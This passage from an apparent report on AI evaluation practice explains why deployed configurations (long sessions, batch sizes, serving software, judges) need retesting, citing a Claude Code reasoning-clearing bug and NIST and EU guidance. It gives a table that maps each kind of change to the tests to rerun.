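Software outside the model can fail too. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, summarizes a later Anthropic account of three faults in Claude Code, its programming tool. One change was meant to clear the model's older reasoning once, after a session had been idle for over an hour, but it cleared the reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful. The model was unchanged, and a suite of single questions would never have triggered the fault. A product with long sessions therefore needs some test conversations that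 pause and resume.

### Official guidance

Official guidance supports testing the deployed configuration. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology calls for measuring a system's performance under conditions similar to deployment and monitoring it in production. The safety and security chapter of the EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which covers the most advanced models, calls for evaluations that match the expected context of use, for example by giving the model equivalent tools. Neither document specifies which batch sizes to run or how many flips are too many, which leaves those decisions to developers.

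Developers' published practice follows this procedure more closely for system prompts than for hardware settings. The Anthropic and OpenAI system cards discussed earlier separate the model from the instructions or safeguards around it, but they don't isolate the effects of batching or compression.

### When to run the tests again

A release decision applies to one configuration, and live services change constantly. The developer can decide in advance which changes trigger which tests:

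| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| New weights, fine-tuning or a different compression method | The whole procedure |
| System prompt, chat template or sampling defaults | Harmful requests and harmless lookalikes in the production configuration |
| Serving software, compiler, kernels or GPU type | The full range of batch sizes |
| A higher batch limit, or traffic outside the tested range | The new batch sizes |
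| Routing or load balancing | A sample of prompts through the public route, from several separate sessions |
| A new fingerprint, or a rise in DiFR's average gap | A comparison with the configuration record, then whichever tests the change calls for |
| A new version of the judge | Rescoring of the saved responses from both configurations |

The hardware row matters even when the model stays the same, because Banterhearts Research Lab expects a different GPU or serving program to produce a different set of flipped prompts. The lab hasn't tested this.

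Most reruns can start with a small check. Kadadekar proposes comparing outputs at the production batch setting and going further only if the text is unstable or refusals flip. A developer could save a few hundred prompts with their greedy responses, including the boundary prompts from the original test, and rerun them after every update. On a batch-invariant server, any changed text suggests that something in the calculation has changed. On an ordinary server some text will change anyway, so the developer needs to measure how often that happens by repeating the runs before the update.
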